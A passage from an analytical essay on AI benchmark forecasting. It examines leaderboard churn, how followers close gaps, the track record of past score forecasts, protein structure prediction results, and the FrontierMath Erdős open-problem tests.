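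Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were equally close. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead by 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0 in the summer table, and Fable 5 was ahead again in Epoch AI's September data. Neither model had changed in a way that would explain these reversals. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores together as new results arrive, and the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

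If a new leader counts only when its interval lies entirely above the old leader's, the lead changed once in this period, on 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out, eight and a half months after GPT-5. That rule is too strict, because some of the error is common to all the models and cancels when they are compared, so the number of meaningful changes is somewhere between one and six. For forecasting, the frequent changes mainly make it hard to predict which model will lead next. The next leader's score is much easier to predict, because the record rises at a similar rate whichever model leads.

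### What closes a gap

Publication and released code closed the gaps at CASP, but even a result released without its method shows followers that the problem can be solved. AlQuraishi argues that before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew whether an accurate solution was within reach. He thought that once people knew, most of the remaining problems became engineering problems, and competent specialists could see which pieces they needed. A follower can then fund an approach that would have been a gamble for the leader.

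Followers can also learn from a leader's outputs through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. They can do this whenever the public can use the stronger model, even if its weights are secret. Epoch AI considers distillation and the movement of talent as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to keep up. Scores alone can't show how much of a follower's progress came from copying and how much from its own research.

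Reaching a score later usually takes less computing than reaching it first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 on the ECI in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a seventh as much computing. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months later, with about an eighty-sixth of the estimated computing. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4 may have used an unusually large amount of computing for its score. But the later models used less computing even if those estimates are several times too high.

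### What keeps a gap open, or hides it

The same cost advantage doesn't help a follower take the lead, because setting a new record usually takes more computing power than anyone has used before. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget may be able to stay within several months of the leader indefinitely but never catch up.

Leaders can also withhold what followers need. Scientists can now download AlphaFold 3's weights for some non-commercial uses, but only at DeepMind's discretion. Understanding AI quotes Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, on the need to balance scientists' access against commercial drug discovery at a sister company, Isomorphic Labs. But a leader's potential customers may fund a follower. Drug companies that don't want to depend on Google pay much of the computing cost of AlQuraishi's OpenFold project in return for early access to its models.

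Private data may protect a lead for longer than secret code. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, relaying a report in Nature, describes a group of drug companies that trained OpenFold 3 on more than 20,000 of their own protein structures. That model did much better than models trained on public data. A rival can rewrite a program from a published description, but would have to repeat years of laboratory work to get those structures. If the companies never enter their model in CASP, the best method for drug research could be missing from the blind record.

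Restricted release has a similar effect on the record in general AI. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations were using it before the public could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch AI doesn't claim that Mythos found all of them, but the model's effects may have been visible in the software industry before most outsiders could test it.

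Some systems are tested but not released. Google's AI co-mathematician had the highest known score on the old version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, yet Epoch AI lists it as unreleased and gives it no ECI score, so it can't count as a leader in any calculation of tenure or lag on that index.

These delays make measured lags too short. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to partners in April and sells it to the public in June, and a follower releases an equal model in October. The lag between public releases is four months, but the first company had the ability nine months before the follower's release. The follower may have held its own model back too, which would offset some of the error. A forecaster would need to know when each company finished training to measure the real lag, and companies rarely publish those dates.

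## How accurate have forecasts of benchmark scores been?

AlQuraishi forecast roughly the right protein scores but expected them two years later than they came. One case can't show how well people forecast benchmarks in general, but since 2019 several groups have collected forecasts before the results came out, and many of those results are now available.

### Three years early on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One question was about MATH, a public set of mathematics contest problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the record to be 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it was 50.3%.

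The forecast was off by 38 points, but points are hard to compare across tests, and people planning ahead usually care more about how far off the timing was. The same forecasters expected a score of about 52% in June 2025, so scores came close to that level three years early.

Both measures depend heavily on the deadline. Minerva, the language model that set the record, came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

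The forecasters also gave 90% intervals for the four benchmarks Steinhardt had asked about, and two of the results fell outside them. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the results independent, there would have been only about a 5% chance of two or more misses. One participant later recalled that Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval could be, which may partly explain the misses.

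Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scores a second round, including forecasts he made in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from school to professional level, the record was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Neither percentile is extreme, so neither result should have surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, almost 14 points too low.

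Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been right. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, while the actual gain was about 18. By his estimate, the largest part came from training a model on worked solutions, which he had only partly anticipated. He had also forgotten that newer models would have more training data. A forecast can be nearly right because several mistakes cancel out, and writing down the reasons makes it possible to see when this has happened.

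Soon after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether the result should count, since many mathematics contests ban calculators. Counting it would have raised the record by 15 points, so anyone forecasting a benchmark needs to know its rules on tools as well as the trend.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

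A much larger group made forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* dates to June–October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what later happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

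| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave the IMO result a lower probability than the 16% Yudkowsky had offered a year earlier. The superforecasters did poorly partly because their information was out of date. Steinhardt points out that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th-percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, a level Minerva had already almost reached.

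The experts clearly did better on these four questions, but how much better depends on how closely the questions are related. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts would have given this set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so someone who misjudged that would get all of them wrong. If the four are effectively one question, the fair ratio is the fourth root of 65, or a little under 3.

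The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

### Two questions about proteins

In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win the main category of the 2022 CASP round. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) records a 90% community forecast from 127 forecasters. DeepMind didn't enter, so the answer was no.

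For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The community's 90% forecast scored 0.81. An essay that Metaculus published before the round gave 40%, which would have scored 0.16. Its writer expected Alphabet to win if it took part, but thought the chance of it taking part was only about even, because the company might prefer to show off more applied work. The community could have been right about whose method was best and still scored badly, because the outcome also depended on whether Alphabet took part.

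Another Metaculus question asks whether there will be a breakthrough in predicting protein structure before 2031. From early 2019, forecasters put the chance above 80%. AlphaFold 2 arrived in late 2020, but it didn't meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough, and Metaculus later showed the question still open at 99%. The forecast also didn't specify when the breakthrough would come. If the chance was the same each year, 80% over twelve years works out to about 12.5% a year, or 23% by the end of 2020, so forecasters probably didn't expect a breakthrough that soon.

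### The forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results, reports that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were hardly a neutral sample. At about the same time, Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts based on Elo ratings for three of the same benchmarks.

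The table compares these forecasts with the earlier ones. Because the outcomes are record scores, the table shows Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the best available harnesses wherever they made one.

| Made | Forecaster | Method | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Blindness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From early 2019 | Metaculus crowd | Judgement | Over 80% for a protein breakthrough before 2031 | Still open | – | – |
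| Aug 2021 | Hypermind | Judgement | MATH 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 too low | Public |
| Aug 2021 | Hypermind | Judgement | MMLU 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 too low | Public |
| Dec 2021 | Metaculus crowd | Judgement | 90% that Alphabet wins CASP15 | No | Too high | Prospective |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | Trends and listed causes | MATH: result at 41st percentile | 69.6% | Slightly too high | Public |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | Trends and listed causes | MMLU: result at 66th percentile | 86.4% | Slightly too low | Public |
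| July 2022 | Hypermind | Judgement | MMLU 72.5% | 86.4% | 14 too low | Public |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | Judgement | 8.6% for IMO gold | Gold in 2025 | Too low | New problems each year |
| About Jan 2025 | AI Digest survey | Median judgement | SWE-bench Verified 88% | 80.9% | 7 too high | Public |
| About Jan 2025 | AI Digest survey | Median judgement | Cybench 62% | 82% | 20 too low | Public |
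| About Jan 2025 | AI Digest survey | Median judgement | OSWorld 60% | 72.6% | 13 too low | Public, with changing tasks |
| About Jan 2025 | AI Digest survey | Median judgement | RE-Bench 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | Public, open-ended |
| About Jan 2025 | AI Digest survey | Median judgement | FrontierMath 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 too low | Mostly held out |
| Feb 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | Curve through Elo | SWE-bench Verified 87% | 80.9% | 6 too high | Public |
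| Feb 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | Curve through Elo | Cybench 66% | 82% | 16 too low | Public |
| Feb 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | Curve through Elo | RE-Bench 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low | Public, open-ended |

Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench sets the starting code's score at 0 and the human experts' baseline at 1, and a model can score above 1.

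The Cybench forecasts were low for two reasons, judging by the few dozen explanations forecasters gave. Some thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. That was sensible to consider, but the companies reported the scores anyway.

Epoch AI's reviewer found the overshoot on SWE-bench Verified puzzling. He estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, and the many models Epoch had run had collectively solved 87% of the set, though no single model had. OpenAI's later audit found unfair tests that put the effective ceiling at about 84%, which suggests a simpler explanation for the overshoot.

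The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because the overall median of 40% combined two groups of forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before that was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, whereas the result used to judge the forecasts came from Epoch AI's test, on which o3 never scored above 18.7%.

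Participants could add 80% intervals to their forecasts. About 81% of the 684 valid intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly the share expected if the intervals were well calibrated. Coverage was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on Cybench. But with only five results, there were only five tests of calibration, and one different result could have changed the average substantially.

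The same forecasters did worse at predicting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It reached $30.4 billion, while the median forecast was $16 billion, and only 58% of their intervals contained the actual figure.

### Did people beat a trend line?

A forecast can be close because the question was easy. To allow for this, one can compare its error with that of a mechanical baseline:

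skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no better than the baseline. One simple baseline assumes that the record will stay the same. The Cybench record was 35% when the survey opened, so this baseline missed by 47 points, while the survey's median forecast missed by 20, which gives a skill of 0.57. On SWE-bench Verified, where o3 had already reached 71.7%, the skill was only 0.23. The median beat the no-change baseline on all five benchmarks, but this is a weak test because a record can only rise.

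The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues are a harder test because they come from a fitted curve and have the same target date. Their curve was slightly closer than the survey on SWE-bench Verified (by one point) and Cybench (by four points). The survey was far closer on RE-Bench, missing by 0.03 while the curve missed by 0.40.

Pimpale and colleagues may have been less accurate than the survey on RE-Bench because they had scores from only eight models, which METR had tested with little effort to get their best performance. They also fitted the curve almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models, and warned that their forecasts might be too cautious as a result. Survey respondents could take reasoning models into account, and many who gave high forecasts for RE-Bench did. Still, the survey's near-exact result was partly luck, since the score of 1.13 came from one model on five of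 the seven tasks.

The curve's errors can also be measured in time. It predicted that RE-Bench scores would match the human experts around December 2026, which was at least a year too late. The 95% interval contained the real date if models reached that level after August 2025, but the interval was nearly eight years wide, so this is weak evidence of accuracy. On Cybench, a log-odds line through 66% in January 2026 and the forecast of 90% for that December passes 82% in about July, so the 16-point error was equivalent to roughly half a year.

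The 2022 tournament had more questions, but they were less relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 resolved questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still showed no sign of beating the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where simple rules do well, but assuming no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks.

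Human forecasters have not clearly beaten extrapolation, and the closest comparison covers three benchmarks. Judgement seems most useful when forecasters know something not yet reflected in the fitted data, as they did about reasoning models. Forecasters who ignored the past scores on Cybench would probably have done better by extrapolating from them.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Eleven of the fifteen scored forecasts in the table were too low, and the pattern continued into 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of METR's time horizon for the whole year that already looked much too conservative by early March.

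Eleven out of fifteen would be fairly strong evidence if the forecasts were independent, but several of them share an outcome, and nearly all depend on the same few companies' models. If n errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information on the average error as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The formula gives 1.7 for the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, with an illustrative correlation of 0.5. A year of unexpectedly fast progress in reasoning would shift most of the five errors in the same direction, and the next year could shift them back.

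Some forecasts have also been too high. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters overestimated the score on one of their four benchmarks, a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, by about four points. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved AI questions out of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Earlier work that Prieto cites looked at 64 Metaculus questions on AI up to 2021 and found weak evidence that forecasters tended to expect more progress than there was. MATH and MMLU may have become famous as forecasting questions partly because their results were so surprising.

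People in the 2022 tournament expected too much from green technology. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high. The low forecasts for AI therefore don't seem to come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

Forecasters probably underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022, but by 2025 the errors were smaller and more mixed. Steinhardt's second round suggests that practice helped, since he was surprised by how high the 2021 forecasts were and then did well a year later. Adding a fixed amount to every trend to correct for past underestimates would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecasts worse.

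### Were blind tests easier to forecast?

Keeping a test's problems hidden should make its scores slightly easier to forecast, because leaked answers can raise a public test's scores at any time without warning. There are too few forecasts to show whether it does. FrontierMath is the only mostly hidden test in the table with a forecast in points, and its median forecast was accurate because errors cancelled out. Its problems also had faults that may have limited scores to about 58%, which outsiders could not have known. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer expected scores clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he still thinks a forecast of 75% would have been reasonable.

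Forecasts for the other blind tests were less accurate, for unrelated reasons. Almost everyone expected AI to win gold at the IMO, where the problems are new each year, later than it did. The Metaculus crowd misjudged who would enter CASP, and AlQuraishi could not have foreseen AlphaFold 2. Errors on public tests ranged from less than one point to 38 points. A fair comparison would need forecasts made on the same day for public and hidden versions of the same test, which none of these groups collected.

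### Language models as forecasters

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that, as of mid-2025, the best language models still trailed superforecasters on general questions about future events, though they may have matched the average user of a forecasting site. Language models can read far more of the evidence than people can, so they might do better on benchmark scores if people struggle to beat a trend line.

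Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models forecast scientific advances, including AI papers and new records on AI leaderboards, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built the questions from 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026. The main results cover events after each model's training data ended, so the model had to forecast the answer instead of remembering it.

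No model was right more than 53% of the time when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The models did much better at picking the method behind an advance from four options. GPT-5.4 got 79% right, while random guessing would have scored 25%. Recognising a promising approach seems to be a different skill from judging whether and when it will work.

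The models' dates were also too late. GPT-5.4's median error was six and a half months, and GPT-4o's was more than two years. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are too cautious about timing, but their choice of events makes the models look more cautious than they are. If ten advances all seemed likely to arrive around 2028 and one arrived in 2025, only that one could be in a collection that ends in March 2026. A reasonable forecast of 2028 would then count as three years late, and the nine slower advances would not be included to offset the error.

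The same problem affects one of the comparisons. Guessing the average date of the events every time scored 0.86 out of 1 on GPT-5.4's questions, while the model scored 0.27. But nobody could have known that average in advance, and GPT-5.4's events all fall within about seven months.

The models predicted the dates of AI advances more accurately than those in any other field, with an average score of 0.48 across the models. Wu and colleagues calculate the score for an error of t months as e^(−0.1t), so a forecaster who was always about seven months off would score about 0.48. In physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, the scores correspond to errors of more than a year. Most of the AI advances were papers, so this average is only a rough guide to how well models forecast benchmark scores.

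On a sample of 100 AI events, human participants who read the same documents as GPT-4o answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model. Their date estimates also scored higher, at 0.65 compared with 0.54. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because they answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but they could still have known roughly how fast AI had progressed. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, so a newer one might narrow the gap.

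Wu and colleagues have also started asking models about future events, which avoids choosing events by their outcome. One question concerns OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the computer-use benchmark. The record was 79.6% in April 2026, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

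## Does a high blind score mean the capability has arrived?

People who forecast benchmark scores usually want to know when a capability will arrive, for example when a biologist can skip an experiment or a machine can do mathematical research. Proteins are a good case for checking whether a high score means the capability has arrived, because blind scores for single proteins came close to their practical limit in 2020 and researchers have had several years since to use the programs.

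### What "solved" meant for proteins

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) quotes John Moult, CASP's co-founder, as saying in 2020 that the problem was "in some sense" solved. AlphaFold 2's average GDT_TS was close to 90, the usual threshold for experimental accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues are more careful in their report on the 2024 round, where they write that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of computing the structures of single protein chains, often with an accuracy comparable to experiment. Their claim excludes some single chains and everything that involves more than one molecule.

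GDT_TS also doesn't measure everything that matters about a predicted structure. It uses one carbon atom per amino acid, so it ignores the side chains, which are responsible for much of a protein's chemistry. Its tightest cutoff is 1 Å, so an error of 0.9 Å doesn't lower the score. And because it is an average, it can hide a serious local mistake. If a prediction for a protein of 300 amino acids places 285 within 1 Å of their true positions and the other 15 more than 8 Å away, it scores 95. But if those 15 form the pocket where a drug should bind, the prediction is useless for designing that drug.

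GDT_TS also compares a model with one measured shape, although many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and some parts of proteins have no stable shape. CASP has added separate tests for these cases and for other tasks. The table gives results from the 2024 round.

| Task | Targets | Result | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 54 evaluation units | Best GDT_TS of at least 90 on 33 | Very large proteins |
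| Protein complexes | 40 | Typical score of 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains | Choosing the best of many candidate models |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | 8 | Poor on three | No shared evolutionary record between the two partners |
| RNA | 42 | Poor unless a similar structure was known | Few known structures to learn from |
| Position of a small molecule on a protein | Four sets from drug companies | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3 | Occasional large failures |
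| Strength of that binding | Subset of the same | Weak agreement with experiment | Unclear |
| Proteins and other molecules with several shapes | 10 | Five partial successes, one of them accurate | Few examples of alternative shapes |

For complexes, programs often produce a good model but don't rank it first. The MassiveFold team gave entrants about 8,040 candidate models for each of many targets and asked them to pick the best. On most targets at least one group picked a model close to the best available, but no group did so consistently. The best entrant did slightly worse than a simple method that picks the model most like the others, and that method's picks typically scored about 0.1 below the best available model on a scale from 0 to 1. For single proteins, picking by AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores lost only about 0.02 on a similar scale. CASP's curves, which show the best result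 from any group, therefore overstate what a biologist with one program will get, and they overstate it more for complexes than for single proteins.

The success rate for small molecules depends on the error threshold. Computational researchers count a predicted position as a success if its error is below 2.5 Å, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding what to make next would want about 1 Å. AlphaFold 3 met the stricter standard on roughly half the compounds. The compounds were also fairly easy, since they bind to well-known drug targets and the Protein Data Bank contained similar fragments for many of them. On another benchmark, such methods did much worse on new kinds of complex.

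Binding strength is the clearest case of a neighbouring ability that didn't follow. CASP measured it with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of compounds:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

The best method's τ was 0.42, so it ordered about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. CASP then gave the entrants the measured structures and let them try again, but their predictions didn't improve. So even with a perfect structure predictor, these groups couldn't have reliably told which of two compounds binds more tightly.

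### What biologists did with the predictions

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, so economists can compare research before and after the release. In *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced publications that cite the main AlphaFold 2 papers, directly or through other papers. They compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, including those who had adopted other recent advances, and matched researchers on their earlier characteristics.

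Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental protein structures, and their proteins tended to be less like those already known. They published only 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2, but the researchers did not receive significantly more clinical citations overall.

Hill and Stein found that laboratories across the field deposited experimental structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold as before. Both findings can be true. If AlphaFold's users had produced a tenth of all structures, a 47% increase in their output would have raised the total by less than 5%. Selection may also explain some of the difference. Productive laboratories may adopt new tools first, and a biologist who uses a predicted structure to finish an experiment will probably cite AlphaFold when publishing the result. Ampudia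 Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't establish strict causation.

Hill and Stein find that AlphaFold changed how experiments work. To turn X-ray data into a structure, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, which generally has to share at least 30% of its amino acid sequence. They can now start from a prediction instead, and they began using this shortcut much more for proteins without a close measured relative. So AlphaFold has so far made experiments easier rather than replacing them, although incentives to publish measured structures may also be why laboratories still run them.

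To look for effects further downstream, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structures were already known in 2021 with proteins whose structures first became available through AlphaFold. Basic research shifted towards the second group. In one case, AlphaFold's structure of a little-studied protein called Tmem81 helped a team propose how zebrafish sperm recognise an egg, and the team then tested the idea in the laboratory. But Hill and Stein found no similar shift in published experiments that test whether potential drugs bind to a protein. Those data are noisy, cover only about three years and miss most of what companies do in private. Still, the result fits CASP's finding that a good structure isn't enough to predict binding strength.

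### From known answers to open problems

GPT-6 Astra answered 40 of the 41 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but mathematicians already knew those answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested the same model on problems nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects questions posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 of the 652 still open, looking for difficult ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

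Nobody, including the examiners, knows the answers to this test's problems, which makes marking hard. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore require a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

In the first results, published in September 2026, Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models solved none, although GPT-5.5 had scored about 75% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%. A score of zero on 68 problems is imprecise. If all the problems were equally hard, a model with a 4% chance of solving each one would still solve none about once in 16 runs. Astra's lead seems real, though, because it solved its two problems again in every further attempt, five on one and three on the other.

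The low scores partly reflect the requirement to write proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the argument needed. A model could find a correct proof but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalising it.

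Another test, First Proof, uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. Thirty referees judged the second round's written proofs without requiring Lean. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right. This score is much closer to the FrontierMath scores than to the Erdős scores. But a mathematician had already found a short proof for every First Proof problem, so the higher score could reflect easier problems as well as the more forgiving format.

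### Seventeen problems by the end of October

With larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more Erdős problems, for a total of five. One, from 1931, was perhaps Erdős's first serious question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That isn't a benchmark score, because it counts solutions by anyone, human or machine, but many of the solutions came from a single release of mathematical papers by OpenAI on 6 October. Anyone who took the September score as a lasting limit on AI mathematics would have been wrong within two months.

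The release also shows how loosely people use the word "solved". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports at least 372 solved problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims to have fully solved about 6% of them. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

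The newspaper counts 127 problems with formal proofs, while Leech and colleagues count 42% of the 372, or about 156. A formal proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge-led team found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the Lean proof released alongside it. The team's leader thinks the Lean proof probably solves the problem, but in a different way from the paper. Epoch's test avoids part of this difficulty by fixing the Lean statement before the model starts.

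The October solutions also make it harder to use the benchmark to track progress over time. Future models may train on them, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still open when the models' training data ended. If it removed all 17 solved problems, the remaining 51 would probably be harder than the original set, and Astra's official score would fall from two to zero.

A forecast that AI will solve a problem could come true with a correct proof that still lacks what some mathematicians want from a solution. In September, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. Adamczewski and Bloom expect the effect on mathematics to depend on experts understanding the new arguments. They also point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find good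 ones.

### Why good scores don't carry over fully

Test makers need problems with answers they can check, which excludes much real work. Results on open problems also depend heavily on which problems are chosen. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce successes but not failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

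Clear scoring helps developers as well as examiners. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. When a computer can mark an answer, a developer can train a model on millions of attempts. Judging whether a research question is good or a business decision is wise would be expensive at that scale. METR's November 2026 update fits this pattern, with continued gains on tasks a computer can check and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement.

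Success rates in companies' own records of real work are also lower than those on the hardest benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents still failed at more than half of their two-to-eight-hour research tasks. These tasks differ from FrontierMath problems in subject and grading as well as realism, so we can't attribute the gap to realism alone.

Long projects also require more reliability than a test made up of separate questions. Suppose a system gets each step of a project right 97.6% of the time, the same as Astra's FrontierMath score. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, it will complete ten steps correctly 78% of the time and 50 steps only 30% of the time. Lean catches errors as the model works, so mistakes matter less in proofs than in tasks that usually have no such checker, such as factual recall. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon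 AI model* (2026) reports that the best model on one test of knowledge and hallucination scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, even though it led a general index of AI ability.

Whether anyone uses an existing capability depends on its cost. Each attempt at an Erdős problem cost $300 and two of 68 succeeded, so each solution cost about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important problem. Counting all of Epoch's extra attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. But OpenAI reported results for only 372 of the 4,000 problems. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each result cost nearly 11 times that estimate.

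### Does progress on tests spread to other tasks?

A forecaster could accept all this and still expect untested abilities to improve along with tested ones. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests that some general ability underlies many of the scores. For instance, Ho and colleagues' single capability number tracked METR's time horizons more closely than a typical benchmark did.

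That evidence is weaker than it looks because newer models are better at nearly everything. Any two abilities that have both improved since 2023 will be correlated across models, even if developers trained each ability separately. Comparing models released at about the same time is a stricter test. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall ECI in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it trailed Fable 5.1, 164 to 167.

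If these subject scores are on the same scale as the overall index, Astra's mathematics score was six points above its software engineering score, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. That gap is small compared with the roughly 40 points the record has risen since GPT-4, so a forecaster who knew only Astra's mathematics score could have guessed its coding score fairly well. But both subjects have plenty of automatically marked problems to train on, so we can't infer much from this comparison about work that is hard to mark.

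The Erdős results give some support for a common factor. Of the models that had taken both tests, only the one with the highest FrontierMath score solved any Erdős problems. The ranking carried over, but scores were far lower on the Erdős problems.

The 2020 breakthrough in predicting single protein chains spread unevenly to related problems. Accuracy on protein complexes jumped in 2022, when groups adapted AlphaFold to them. RNA prediction had not made a similar jump by 2024, probably because there are far fewer RNA structures to train on. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures containing RNA alone that year. For an untested AI ability, a forecaster could check whether developers have the kind of data, or the easy way of marking answers, that made the tested abilities improve.

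### Abilities nobody was measuring

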